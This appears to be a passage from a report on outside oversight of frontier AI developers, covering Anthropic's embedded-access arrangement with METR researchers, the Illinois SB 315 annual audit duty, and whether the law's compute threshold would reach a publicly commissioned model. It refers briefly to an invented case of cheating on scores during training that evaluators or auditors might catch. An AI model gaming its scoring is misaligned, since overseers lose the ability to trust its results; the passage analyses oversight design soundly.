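Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience, while six people at a frontier laboratory would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Bank inspectors also have a regulator's authority, whereas METR's access depends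 on an agreement with the company it examines.

In the invented case, an embedded evaluator with METR's access might notice the cheating almost as early as an on-site contractor would. It could publish its finding but would have no role in repairing the scoring code, so the arrangement is an examiner contract with unusually deep access. The contract is with the developer, so a public buyer wanting the same protection would need the right to choose the evaluator and receive its reports.

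### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than these voluntary agreements by legally requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third-party auditor every year.

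Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

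The rule on payment prevents a developer from buying a favourable report with a bonus. It would also prevent paying the auditor a bounty for finding faults, so a buyer who wanted both an audit and a bounty would need an auditor on a fixed fee and a separate fault-finder. The developer still chooses the auditor, and could choose a more lenient one the following year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which may give the developer a strong reason to switch.

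The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by publishing and following a safety framework, but doesn't certify that a model is safe. In the invented case, the auditor might find that the developer had ignored its own procedure for investigating suspicious scores, but an annual audit would be unlikely to catch the cheating in time to save the training run.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both may be right, since a firm can be competent to check records but have no agreed standard for judging whether a safeguard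 is good enough.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a published finding of non-compliance could cost it more in lost customers.

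The Act might not cover the kind of model a public body would commission. Ren and colleagues estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, this gives at most 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the Illinois threshold. The buyer of a similar model would probably have to require audits in its contract, and could copy the Act's rules on financial interests and payment.
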